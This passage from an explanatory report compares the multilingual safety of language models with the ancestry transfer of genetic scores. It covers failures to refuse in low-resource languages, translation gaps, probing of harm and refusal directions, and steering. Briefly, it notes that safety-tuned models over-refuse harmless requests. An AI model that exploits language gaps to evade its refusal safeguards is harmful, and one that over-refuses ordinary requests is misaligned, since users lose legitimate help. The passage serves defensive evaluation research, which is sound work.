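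Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. One possibility is that the prompts work best in English because people wrote them in English. The team considers this unlikely because the reversal also appeared on a second dataset, but people wrote those prompts in English too. Their better argument is that every model received the same prompts, while the reversal depended on the model family. The prompts are therefore probably not the only cause, though some model families may be more sensitive to wording that sounds translated.

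### Translation errors

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations from 1 to 5, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps. Automatic measures of translation quality had a weak correlation with the gaps, about −0.10.

Bad translations still produced some of the most extreme gaps. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire" a car became a request to warm one up, and its gap was 8.2, compared with a typical gap of about 0.5. Only 43% of the answers counted as safe, but some of those counted as unsafe may have been sensible replies to a harmless question. Another prompt, about drugging someone's drink, became one about stealing it. The native speakers found six such severe mistranslations among the pairs with the largest gaps, when about two would be expected by chance. Across all 945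 rated translations, the average gap was 0.58 for poor ones and 0.13 for good ones. But only 40 were poor, which is too few to explain much of the overall variation.

Translation errors seem to matter more in tests of knowledge and reasoning. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of five such tests into European languages. They found that translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, even after controlling for whether a model could answer the English original. This doesn't contradict the 1% figure, because errors can have a large effect on the questions that contain them and still explain little of the variation across a whole dataset.

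Some prompts had extreme gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural mismatch in 12. One prompt asked for an American senator's Social Security number, a kind of identifier that some countries don't have. Cultural mismatch is a plausible contributor to the gaps, but 30 cases are too few to establish it as a cause.

### Where the gaps are

Prompt gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, where 44% and 34% of the non-anchor prompts had a gap large enough to make them harder to refuse than in English. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%.

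The same unevenness appears in tests unrelated to safety. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested 102 open models on translated maths problems. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, an average of 48% of the problems were significantly harder or easier than in English. The share was highest in Swahili and Telugu, at 63% each. Some of the safety gaps in Swahili may therefore come from models' general weakness in the language rather than anything specific to safety training.

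Zhang and colleagues also found the largest average gaps for prompts about theft, and smaller ones for more abstract harms such as discrimination. But the theft result depends heavily on one prompt, a request to hot-wire a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation, so a developer couldn't find most of the weak spots from those two labels alone.

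### Predicting a language the model has not seen

To test the formula, the team fitted it to nine languages and used it to predict whether answers in the tenth were safe. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer receives a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The formula averaged 0.875, compared with 0.701 for predictions based on each model's overall safety rate.

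This is good evidence that much of the pattern carries over between languages. Models that are safe in nine languages tend to be safe in the tenth, and hard prompts tend to stay hard. The prompt gaps can't be estimated for a language without data, so the formula scored 0.875 with or without them. They did help predict randomly held-out answers from languages already in the data, raising the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939.

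AUC also measures only ranking, so the formula could have an AUC of 0.875 even if it predicted 90% safe answers for a language where the true figure was 60%. A developer could use the formula to guess which prompts will get unsafe answers in a new language, but would still need to test the model in that language to learn how often its answers are unsafe.

The formula did less well on a family of models it had not been fitted to. Its AUC was 0.834, below the 0.863 from looking up how often other models had answered the same prompt safely in the same language.

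### A description of the loss

The genetic formula for relative accuracy also splits a loss into parts, but it derives some of them from a mechanism, using variant frequencies and linkage disequilibrium. Zhang and colleagues estimate every term from the answers. A language difficulty of 0.3 for Swahili means that answers were less safe in Swahili after allowing for the other terms, but it can't show whether the cause was scarce text, missing safety data or something else.

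The split still helps developers decide where to look. If the prompt gap is large, they should check the translation first, and perhaps add training examples for that request. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method on capability tests to find translation errors and questions that depend on local knowledge.

### What the estimates depend on

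The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the method. Standard procedures produced no suitable anchors, because prompts that behaved consistently in one language often did not in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore devised their own rule and tested it on simulated data with known gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, equally likely to be positive or negative, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the gaps made prompts harder to refuse, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random.

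That second case is a serious concern for safety training. If English safety data works less well for many translated prompts, most gaps will point the same way, and the method may attribute them to the overall difficulty of the language. The team estimated that 59% of the gaps were in the harmful direction and 41% in the other, and in simulations based on those estimates the rule beat random choice. But the estimates depend on the anchors. The results also depend on the reference language. When the team replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average.

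The formula also gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language. Dhar and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty carried over fairly well between languages, but its discrimination hardly did. If a prompt separates safe from unsafe models sharply in English but only weakly in Javanese, a single gap can't describe the change, because the safest models will lose more than the others.

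The statistical model also simplifies by using one number for each language model's general safety. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refused one type of harmful request tended to refuse the others. But in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues found that three separate scores predicted results much better than one on a different English test, whose prompts include direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text.

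Even where one number fits the data, it may measure how readily a model refuses requests, harmful or not. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared models on eight English tests. Models that scored well on two standard tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. MultiJail has no matching set of harmless prompts, so it can't be used to check for this pattern. Some of its supposedly harmful prompts are in fact innocent, such as one asking how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number.

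GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and two human evaluators agreed with 93% and 97% of its verdicts in a sample of 300. GPT-5.2 and two other AI judges disagreed most often in Javanese, on 16% of answers, compared with 9.5% in English. Some of the apparent gaps in Javanese may therefore be judging errors, although overall, disagreement between judges was only weakly related to the size of a gap.

Zhang and colleagues tested only models they class as closed, and their formula could mislead researchers who apply it to small open models, whose harmless answers often reflect poor language skills. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi after reading a web page. Of the harmless answers they sampled, only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5%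 cited language difficulties or were generic, mistaken or incoherent.

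## Whether models recognise harm in the languages where they fail to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell which happened. "Recognising" harm here means only that the activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

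The remedy depends on whether a model recognises harm in the requests it fails to refuse. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Khmer has to learn the difference, while a model that can may need only a small adjustment.

### Scoring a request for harm

Aziz and colleagues examined the activations of the same three models whose refusal rates they had measured in 23 languages. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a request, at one layer (a stage of the model's processing). The harmfulness direction is then

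direction = (harmful mean − harmless mean) ÷ length of that difference

To score a new request, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and added up the results. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. In an invented example with only two, harmful requests average (3, 5) and harmless ones average (0, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (2, 4) then scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 4) = 4.4.

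AUC again measures the separation. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all, even where the models seldom refused. Strengthening the direction inside the models also made them refuse more often, which suggests that it contributes to refusal and doesn't merely correlate with harm. But harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

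### Shifted scores and lost signals

Lower scores can reduce refusals even if the model separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Suppose a model refuses every request that scores above 2, and that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three invented cases.

| Case | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUC | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
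|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Shifted scores | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 50% | almost 0% |
| Lost signal | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 16% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 completely repairs the shifted case, but no threshold can repair the case where the signal is lost. To refuse 98% of harmful requests there, the model would also have to refuse 84% of harmless ones.

A downward shift in all scores doesn't fully explain the observed results. It would have made the models refuse fewer harmless requests in low-resource languages, but they refused more (10%, against 1% in high-resource languages). Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, and the automated judge mistakenly counted some answers as refusals. But the rate was still 6.5% without Yoruba, so the separation between harmful and harmless requests has probably weakened too.

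An AUC of 0.85 also leaves a lot of overlap between harmful and harmless requests. Under the same assumptions, the two averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 in the English example, and a threshold that refused 90% of harmful requests would also refuse about 43% of harmless ones.

### How far a few examples repair the threshold

Aziz and colleagues kept the high-resource direction but chose a new threshold for each low-resource language, using a few harmful requests in that language and an equal number of harmless ones. One or two of each often noticeably improved classification. With so few examples, this usually worked better than computing a new direction for the language.

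A variant that combined several high-resource directions helped Llama more. On the MultiJail prompts, one example of each kind raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless requests) from 0.65 to 0.77.

The team then used this kind of classifier while the models wrote their replies. If the classifier labelled a request harmful, they adjusted the activations to encourage refusal; otherwise, they adjusted them to discourage it. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over six low-resource languages.

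| Model | Unmodified | Classifier with high-resource examples only | With 32 more of each kind from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Most of the improvement in Qwen and Gemma needed no examples from the target language. Llama got worse without them, because the threshold that suited its scores in high-resource languages was wrong for low-resource ones.

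The repair was also incomplete. The extra examples raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, still below the 87.9% in high-resource languages. Results for Amharic remained especially weak, with a difference of only about 22 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model answered even with the adjustment. A better threshold would do little to prevent those failures.

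Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.912 with examples from the language being tested and 0.908 with examples from a different one. Llama's average fell from 0.804 to 0.628. They found no consistent advantage for examples from the same language family or script, although six languages are too few to rule one out.

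### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They studied three models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture.

For each language, the team subtracted the average activations for harmless text from those for harmful questions, without scaling the result. They then calculated how much of the English difference remained:

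share retained = (English difference · target difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If harmful and harmless requests are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Twi along the same direction, Twi retains 10% of the English separation.

With the literal translations, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language retained less than 10%, while Swahili in Llama retained 27%. Six of the 12 figures were negative, meaning harmful questions scored lower on average than harmless text. The localised versions gave similar results, so cultural detail was not the main reason for the low figures.

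A low share doesn't necessarily mean poor separation, because the formula leaves out how much scores vary within each group. If the gap shrank from 10 units to 1 but the standard deviation within each group was only 0.25, the AUC would still be 0.998. Small variation within groups can't explain the negative figures, though.

Differences in models and languages can't fully explain the conflict either, because both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Amharic and Swahili. They measured Llama at different layers (10 and 16), which may matter, but they measured Qwen at neighbouring ones (15 and 16).

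The choice of harmless text is a more likely explanation. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, while Oppong and colleagues used different datasets for different languages, including parallel English and Twi text for Twi. Their subtraction therefore also captures differences in topic, length and style between the datasets, which could easily hide a shared harm signal. Oppong and colleagues also acknowledge that tokenizers break Amharic words into many pieces, which may distort the measurements.

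Their interpretation is closer to Aziz and colleagues' than their figures suggest. They suspect that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Their main evidence is that, within each language, the literal and localised questions produced very similar differences. This is weak support because the team subtracted the same harmless average from both.

### Whether refusal has one direction in every language

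The idea that languages share a refusal direction comes largely from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 languages and found that a direction computed from English requests also influenced refusal in the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked similarly well. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma reduced harmful answers to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

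Wang and colleagues attributed the unsafe answers outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and a score of 1 means they are cleanly separated.

Their own figures show that this explanation is incomplete. In Llama, the silhouette score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

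*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian (closely related to Russian), Tajik (closely related to Persian) and Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia).

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
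| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Languages with poorer separation had more unsafe answers, though five languages in one model are not much evidence. Strengthening the English direction still reduced harmful answers from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests were less reliable, even in those two languages. Both influenced refusal in Belarusian, and the Tajik one also influenced it in English, but neither had the expected effect in Bashkir or Tajik, where the model seldom refused anyway.

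How closely the directions match also depends on the layer. Ivanova measured them at layer 30, but Bashkir's direction most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at layers 20 to 25. A study that looks at only one layer could miss a signal that is present at another. *LASA* (2026) similarly reports that harmful requests in English and Swahili cluster together at intermediate layers.

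How much languages share also depends on the model. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied more specific directions that predict whether a model's answer will be harmful. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, these overlapped with directions that identify the language of the request. In Gemma, the two were largely separate. This may help explain why examples from one language worked so well for another in Gemma, but the study covered none of the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

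### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A single direction may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Wang and colleagues say they measured the stage where a model starts to refuse, after it has identified the harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages, the refusal direction is almost at right angles to the harm-detection direction at every layer. A request can therefore score high on one and low on the other.

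Aziz and colleagues computed their direction at the end of the request, just before the model replies, so some of the downward shift they found could be the missing refusal itself, measured slightly earlier, rather than its cause. Refusal may also have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as those based on safety and those based on a model's limited abilities.

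### Harmless requests that look harmful

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes unsafe answers to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in a model's representations, and bases a training method on this diagnosis. It reports that harmful requests lie closer to harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this difference correlates strongly with the unsafe-answer rate. Its experiments used the same versions of Llama and Qwen as Aziz and colleagues.

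The two findings are compatible if the groups have moved closer together but still overlap little. How much they overlap depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Balani and Panda (2026) tested this directly in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*.

They trained a simple classifier on the activations for English requests and applied it to nine other languages. The easy test compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which Aziz and colleagues also used for their harmless requests. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless requests, such as asking how to kill a computer process, resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

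| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The Amharic classifier was nearly perfect on the easy test and little better than guessing on the hard one. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, showed almost the same pattern. The difference between the tests probably explains much of the disagreement about separation. A model can distinguish a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe in Amharic, yet fail to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one when both mention killing.

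The easy test also allows shortcuts. Its harmful requests and ordinary instructions differ in length, and length alone gives an AUC of 0.69 in English, compared with 0.53 on the hard test.

In one place, Balani and Panda describe the hard test's 200 harmful requests as safe, which raises some doubt about the test. This looks like a mistake, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones.

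Translation is a bigger concern, because many XSTest requests depend on an English double meaning, and a literal translation can turn a harmless question into one that really is about killing. Balani and Panda checked their translations by translating them back into English and comparing the characters with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Overall translation quality therefore doesn't explain the pattern, though this check could easily miss a lost double meaning.

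The falls were also larger in languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into more pieces. Once this was accounted for, the link between the size of the fall and the amount of text in a language was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

A model may hold the information and still score low on the hard test, because the classifier learned only from English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained a separate classifier within each language, using harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in structure and length. The AUC was at least 0.85 except in the languages with the least text, such as Yoruba and Zulu. Swahili was among the languages that did well, so some of its fall in the hard test may reflect a signal that lies in a different direction from the English one.

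The studies suggest that these models recognise obvious harm in most languages, even where they seldom refuse. The evidence that they make finer distinctions is much weaker in low-resource languages, and in Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu some of the signal may be missing.

### Shifts and lost signals in genetics

Polygenic scores can shift or lose their signal too. Ding and colleagues found that average scores often change with genetic distance in ways the trait itself does not. Researchers can correct a shift fairly easily by comparing people with others of similar ancestry. But if a tag variant no longer correlates with its causal variant, this correction won't restore the correlation.

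Geneticists usually measure accuracy with *R*², which is unaffected by a shift that is the same for everyone in a population. A fall in relative accuracy therefore reflects a loss of signal or a change in how much the trait varies for other reasons. A refusal rate, however, can fall either because the signal weakens or because scores shift, so the ratio of 0.50 between low-resource and high-resource refusal rates is not a true counterpart of relative accuracy. AUC is closer, because it is also unaffected by a shift that is the same for all requests.

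Researchers can recentre a polygenic score with DNA from the target population without measuring the trait, but to reset a refusal threshold, developers need requests in the target language that are labelled harmful or harmless. Still, Aziz and colleagues used only 64 examples per language, far fewer than the more than 4,000 preference pairs per language that Krasnodębska and colleagues built for training.

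The comparison between surface cues and tag variants fits less well. Tag variants often stop working in a new population, but in Balani and Panda's tests, the cues that separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions still worked after translation into Amharic, while the finer distinction failed. Translation preserves a request's topic and much of its form, so even a crude signal can carry over. A developer who tests only with ordinary harmless requests could therefore conclude that a model needs a new threshold when it needs to learn that finer distinction.

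## What more diverse genetic cohorts have achieved

When a tag variant stops working in a new population, the most direct remedy is to re-estimate its weight in people from that population. This requires large cohorts because most variants have tiny effects.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute launched one of the earlier efforts, a consortium called PAGE, in 2008. *Genetic underpinnings of the heterogeneous impact of obesity on lipid levels* uses data from 83,376 PAGE participants, of whom about 30% identify as White, 30% as Black, 31% as Hispanic or Latino and 8% as East Asian. Other efforts include BioBank Japan, the US Million Veteran Program, and H3Africa, which supports genetic research in African countries.

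All of Us, the American programme that supplied the smoking and drinking data, aims to recruit a million people. Its June 2026 release includes 535,662 whole genomes. The All of Us Research Program's *Genomic & Multi-omic Research Data Quality Report* shows that 53% of them have the European genetic label. The US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (2026), reports that 86% of participants come from groups historically underrepresented in medical research, but this figure is a poor measure of ancestral diversity because it also counts women, older adults and rural residents.

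Researchers can also pool existing cohorts. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies totalling 5.4 million participants. The table compares this collection with All of Us. All of Us labels each person by genetic similarity to reference samples, whereas the height study grouped whole cohorts by their main ancestry or ethnicity.

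| Group | All of Us genomes | Height study |
|---|---|---|
| European | 284,004 (53.0%) | 4,080,687 (75.8%) |
| American or Hispanic | 97,261 (18.2%) | 455,180 (8.5%) |
| African | 94,465 (17.6%) | 293,593 (5.5%) |
| East Asian | 12,980 (2.4%) | 472,730 (8.8%) |
| South Asian | 5,631 (1.1%) | 77,890 (1.4%) |
| Middle Eastern | 1,292 (0.2%) | – |
| No single label | 40,029 (7.5%) | – |

### Height, before and after

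Yengo and colleagues trained a separate score on each of the five groups and another on all five together, using only variants that passed the strict significance threshold. The table shows how much of the variance in height these scores explained among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank and PAGE.

| Training data | Participants | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| European | 4,080,687 | 5.9% (UK Biobank), 7.0% (PAGE) |
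| African | 293,593 | 8.5% |
| All five groups | about 5.3 million | 10.8% |

Although the African-ancestry cohort was one-fourteenth the size of the European one and yielded only 453 variants, compared with 9,863, its score was more accurate. When the team used about 1.1 million variants instead of only the significant ones, accuracy rose to 14.4% in the UK Biobank and 15.4% in PAGE.

Adding 1.3 million people from the other groups to the European data raised the variance explained from about 6.5% to 10.8%. That is a large improvement, but the combined score explained about 40% of the variance among Europeans, so its accuracy relative to Europeans was still only 0.27.

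Data from the other groups revealed few new regions of the genome that affect height. More than 85% of the significant variants in these groups correlated strongly with a variant that was also significant in Europeans, and only 131 were independent of the European findings. This suggests that the African-ancestry data helped mainly by providing more suitable tags and weights for regions that also affect height in Europeans.

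One of the exceptions is in a gene called *PAWR*. The version associated with greater height has a frequency of 23% in the African-ancestry group and 84% in the European-ancestry group. Each copy adds about 0.034 standard deviations of height in the first group and almost nothing in the second. Yengo and colleagues can't tell whether the effect really differs or whether the variant is a tag that works in only one of the groups.

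### A few thousand people against 300,000

Lehmann, Mackintosh and colleagues (2023) made a more extreme comparison within the UK Biobank in *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*. They trained one set of scores on about 5,000 people of African ancestry and another on about 300,000 of European ancestry, then tested both on other people of African ancestry.

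The European score had almost no predictive value for mean corpuscular volume, the average size of a person's red blood cells. The African-ancestry score did clearly better with a sixtieth of the data. More than half of the variance it explained came from variants with a frequency below 5% in Europeans. The same problem arises with *ALDH2* and drinking in East Asia.

The African-ancestry score was also better at predicting how much red blood cells vary in size. But the European score did better for seven traits, including height, body mass index and asthma, and the two scores differed little for four others. For height, most of the predictive power came from variants common in both groups, so the European data were much more useful.

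The best training population for a trait can also depend on the target population. For mean corpuscular volume, the European-trained score outperformed ancestry-matched scores in people of South Asian, Middle Eastern and mixed American ancestry, and did about as well as the matched score in people of East Asian ancestry.

### When adding people makes a score worse

Lehmann and colleagues also kept about 4,700 people of African ancestry in the training data and gradually added Europeans. Accuracy for people of African ancestry rose markedly for only two traits, height and the average size of platelets (cell fragments that help blood clot). It fell for three red blood cell traits and barely changed for most others.

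They found a similar loss in a simulation where causal effects correlated at 0.7 between the two populations. Training on 4,500 people of African ancestry left accuracy 0.10 below the trait's heritability. With 18,000 Europeans added, the shortfall grew to 0.15. Europeans outnumbered people of African ancestry four to one, so the fitted weights mostly suited Europeans.

None of these comparisons keeps the total size of the cohort fixed, but they suggest that at equal size a matched cohort would probably beat a mixed one for both kinds of trait. If adding Europeans to a cohort makes a score worse, replacing some of its African-ancestry members with Europeans should make it even worse. For height, adding Europeans helps, but Yengo and colleagues' results imply that each of them contributes far less than a person of African ancestry.

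Mixed cohorts can also look worse than they are because of how researchers build the score. In *Correlation-based tests for the formal comparison of polygenic scores in multiple populations*, Gunn and Lunetta (2024) tested the versions of Yengo and colleagues' height scores with about a million variants on All of Us participants. The table shows the combined score's correlation with height minus the correlation for the score trained on the matching group.

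| Group tested | Combined score minus matching score |
|---|---|
| African | −0.115 |
| European | −0.016 |
| East Asian | +0.032 |
| American | +0.039 |

The large loss for African ancestry may come from the method as much as from the mixture of people, although it seems to contradict the earlier result, in which the combined score did best. The combined score in this test relied on linkage disequilibrium estimated from Europeans. That matters more for a score with a million variants, because the method has to divide each effect among many correlated neighbours.

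Among LDL cholesterol scores that used linkage disequilibrium from a mixed sample, Gunn and Lunetta found no significant difference between the combined score and the matching ones. The combined score predicted cholesterol better in the African-ancestry group than in the European one, although people of African ancestry made up only 6% of its training data. This fits the earlier finding that an important cholesterol variant is more common in people of African ancestry. But the African-ancestry group had only 2,752 people, and Gunn and Lunetta warn that the result may not hold in other cohorts.

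### Why more of the same data leaves the ratio unchanged

Tripling the size of a European cohort left relative accuracy unchanged in the simulations by Wang, Guo and colleagues. With a larger cohort, researchers can detect more variants and estimate their effects with less noise, which benefits every population because the score uses the same weights for everyone. But adding Europeans does not change how common those variants are in Nigeria, or how well the tags correlate with the causal variants there. On average, the newly detected tags lose about the same share of their accuracy as the old ones, so the formula for relative accuracy has no term for cohort size.

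Suppose a score's relative accuracy is 0.25 and researchers keep adding Europeans to its training data:

| Variance explained in Europeans | Variance explained in the target population | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| 24% | 6% | 18 points |
| 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The target population gains at every step, but the gap in percentage points widens. If 40% is the most that common variants can explain, the target population stays at 10% no matter how many more Europeans take part. To close the gap, researchers need data that change which tags are chosen and how they are weighted, which usually means data from the target population.

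The ratio may be less stable for real traits, because the simulations assumed that the effects of causal variants were perfectly correlated across populations. When Yengo and colleagues added variants with weaker evidence to their combined height score, accuracy rose from 40% to 42% among Europeans but fell slightly in the African-ancestry group. With mostly European data, some improvements to a score may help only Europeans.

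### What one participant is worth

A funder who wants better predictions for people of African ancestry has to decide how many of them to recruit in place of a larger number of Europeans. An AI developer faces a similar choice between more safety data in English and a smaller amount in Swahili.

The height study gives a rough exchange rate:

4,080,687 Europeans ÷ 293,593 people of African ancestry ≈ 14

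The smaller cohort, with 293,593 people, produced the more accurate score, so fewer people would have been enough to match the European cohort's accuracy. Reaching the same accuracy therefore took more than 14 Europeans for each person of African ancestry. If accuracy had grown in proportion to cohort size, about 223,000 people of African ancestry would have been enough, which gives a ratio of about 18. That ratio is probably too high, because small cohorts find disproportionately few significant variants.

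Lehmann and colleagues' cohorts differed in size by a factor of about 60, which gives two more limits.

| Trait | African-ancestry cohort | European cohort | More accurate score | Value of one African-ancestry participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 293,593 | 4,080,687 | African-ancestry | More than 14 Europeans |
| Height | About 5,000 | About 300,000 | European | Fewer than 60 Europeans |
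| Mean corpuscular volume | About 5,000 | About 300,000 | African-ancestry | More than 60 Europeans |

The two studies used different methods and very different cohort sizes, so the rate for height does not necessarily lie between 14 and 60. The rate is also an average over everyone in a cohort, whereas a funder needs to know what the next participant will add. For height, another European participant adds very little, because the variants already found account for nearly all of the heritability from common variants in Europeans. For a trait that researchers have studied in only 50,000 people, more European participants could still help everyone.

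At a ratio of 14 to one, adding 100,000 participants of African ancestry would improve height prediction in that group at least as much as adding 1.4 million Europeans. The European data are still useful, since the combined score was the most accurate of the three.

### Cost and consent

Large cohorts need funding for many years. The All of Us Research Program had a budget of $541 million in the 2023 financial year, according to Friends of All of Us (2026), a coalition that campaigns for it. The programme expects $122 million in 2027, nearly 80% less than in 2023, according to its *Funding and Research Partnerships*. It had enrolled more than 888,000 people, but the cuts have already reduced recruitment and data collection. It now prioritises keeping its existing participants and protecting their data and samples. Other federal bodies contributed about $106 million in 2026, part of which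 pays for recruiting specific populations.

People also have to be willing to join. *Additive and Multiplicative Effects of Socially Stigmatized Identities Using Linear Regression* describes recruitment at more than 340 sites and online, with help from community organisations and health centres. *A compact encoding of the genome suitable for machine learning prediction* explains that volunteers watch videos about the programme and sign one form to join and another to give DNA. They can leave at any time, and the programme then removes their information from the dataset. The programme also offers participants health-related results from their DNA, which more than 277,000 have received, according to NIH. These measures may build trust, but they also make each genome more expensive to collect.

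### Matching ancestry without matching environment

A cohort can match a target population's ancestry and still differ from it in diet, disease and medical care. Most of the African-ancestry participants in the height study were African Americans, many of whom also have European ancestors, so their data may suit people in Chicago better than people in Lagos. Lehmann and colleagues raise the same concern about people of African ancestry in Britain and South Africa.

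For height, though, environment can't be the whole explanation. *Polygenic Scores for Height in Admixed Populations* (Bitarello and Mathieson, 2020) found that even within cohorts of mixed African and European ancestry, the accuracy of European-trained scores rose steadily with the share of European ancestry.

### Groups that are still too small

South Asia has about a quarter of the world's population, but people of South Asian ancestry made up only 1.4% of the height study. Their data yielded 69 significant variants, compared with 918 for East Asian ancestry.

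Researchers often use small ancestry groups to adjust and test polygenic scores but not to train them. In *Integrating common and rare variants improves polygenic risk prediction across diverse populations*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their UK Biobank scores on 98,103 Europeans and used the other groups only for adjustment and testing.

Small groups are also harder to identify. All of Us labels 1,292 genomes as Middle Eastern, but 4,695 of the participants with genome data describe themselves as Middle Eastern or North African, some of them also as White. Self-description and genetic similarity can differ, but the reference data for this label come from only 126 people. The program warns that its ancestry estimates may be less precise for groups with so few reference samples.

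## Fine-mapping and transfer methods in genetics

Most populations won't have a cohort of 300,000 people soon, so geneticists also try to get better predictions from existing data. They use fine-mapping to search for the causal variants themselves, whose effects seem to be largely shared between ancestries. Transfer methods combine data from a large European cohort with data from a smaller one in the target population.

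### Fine-mapping three variants

An association study tests variants one at a time, so a causal variant and the variants correlated with it all show a link to the trait. Fine-mapping analyses them together and estimates the probability that each is causal given the data, called its posterior probability. Researchers then list the variants from most to least probable, stopping when their probabilities add up to a chosen level such as 90%. This list, called a credible set, probably contains a causal variant.

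In the simplest case, exactly one variant in a region is causal, and every variant is equally likely to be that one before researchers see the data. The formula is then approximately

probability that variant *j* is causal ∝ e^(*z*ⱼ² ÷ 2)

Here *z* is the variant's estimated effect divided by its standard error, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

In an invented example, a region has three variants, A, B and C, and only A is causal. In Europeans, B always occurs with A, and C nearly always does (a correlation of 0.97). In an African population, the correlation with A is only 0.5 for B and 0.75 for C.

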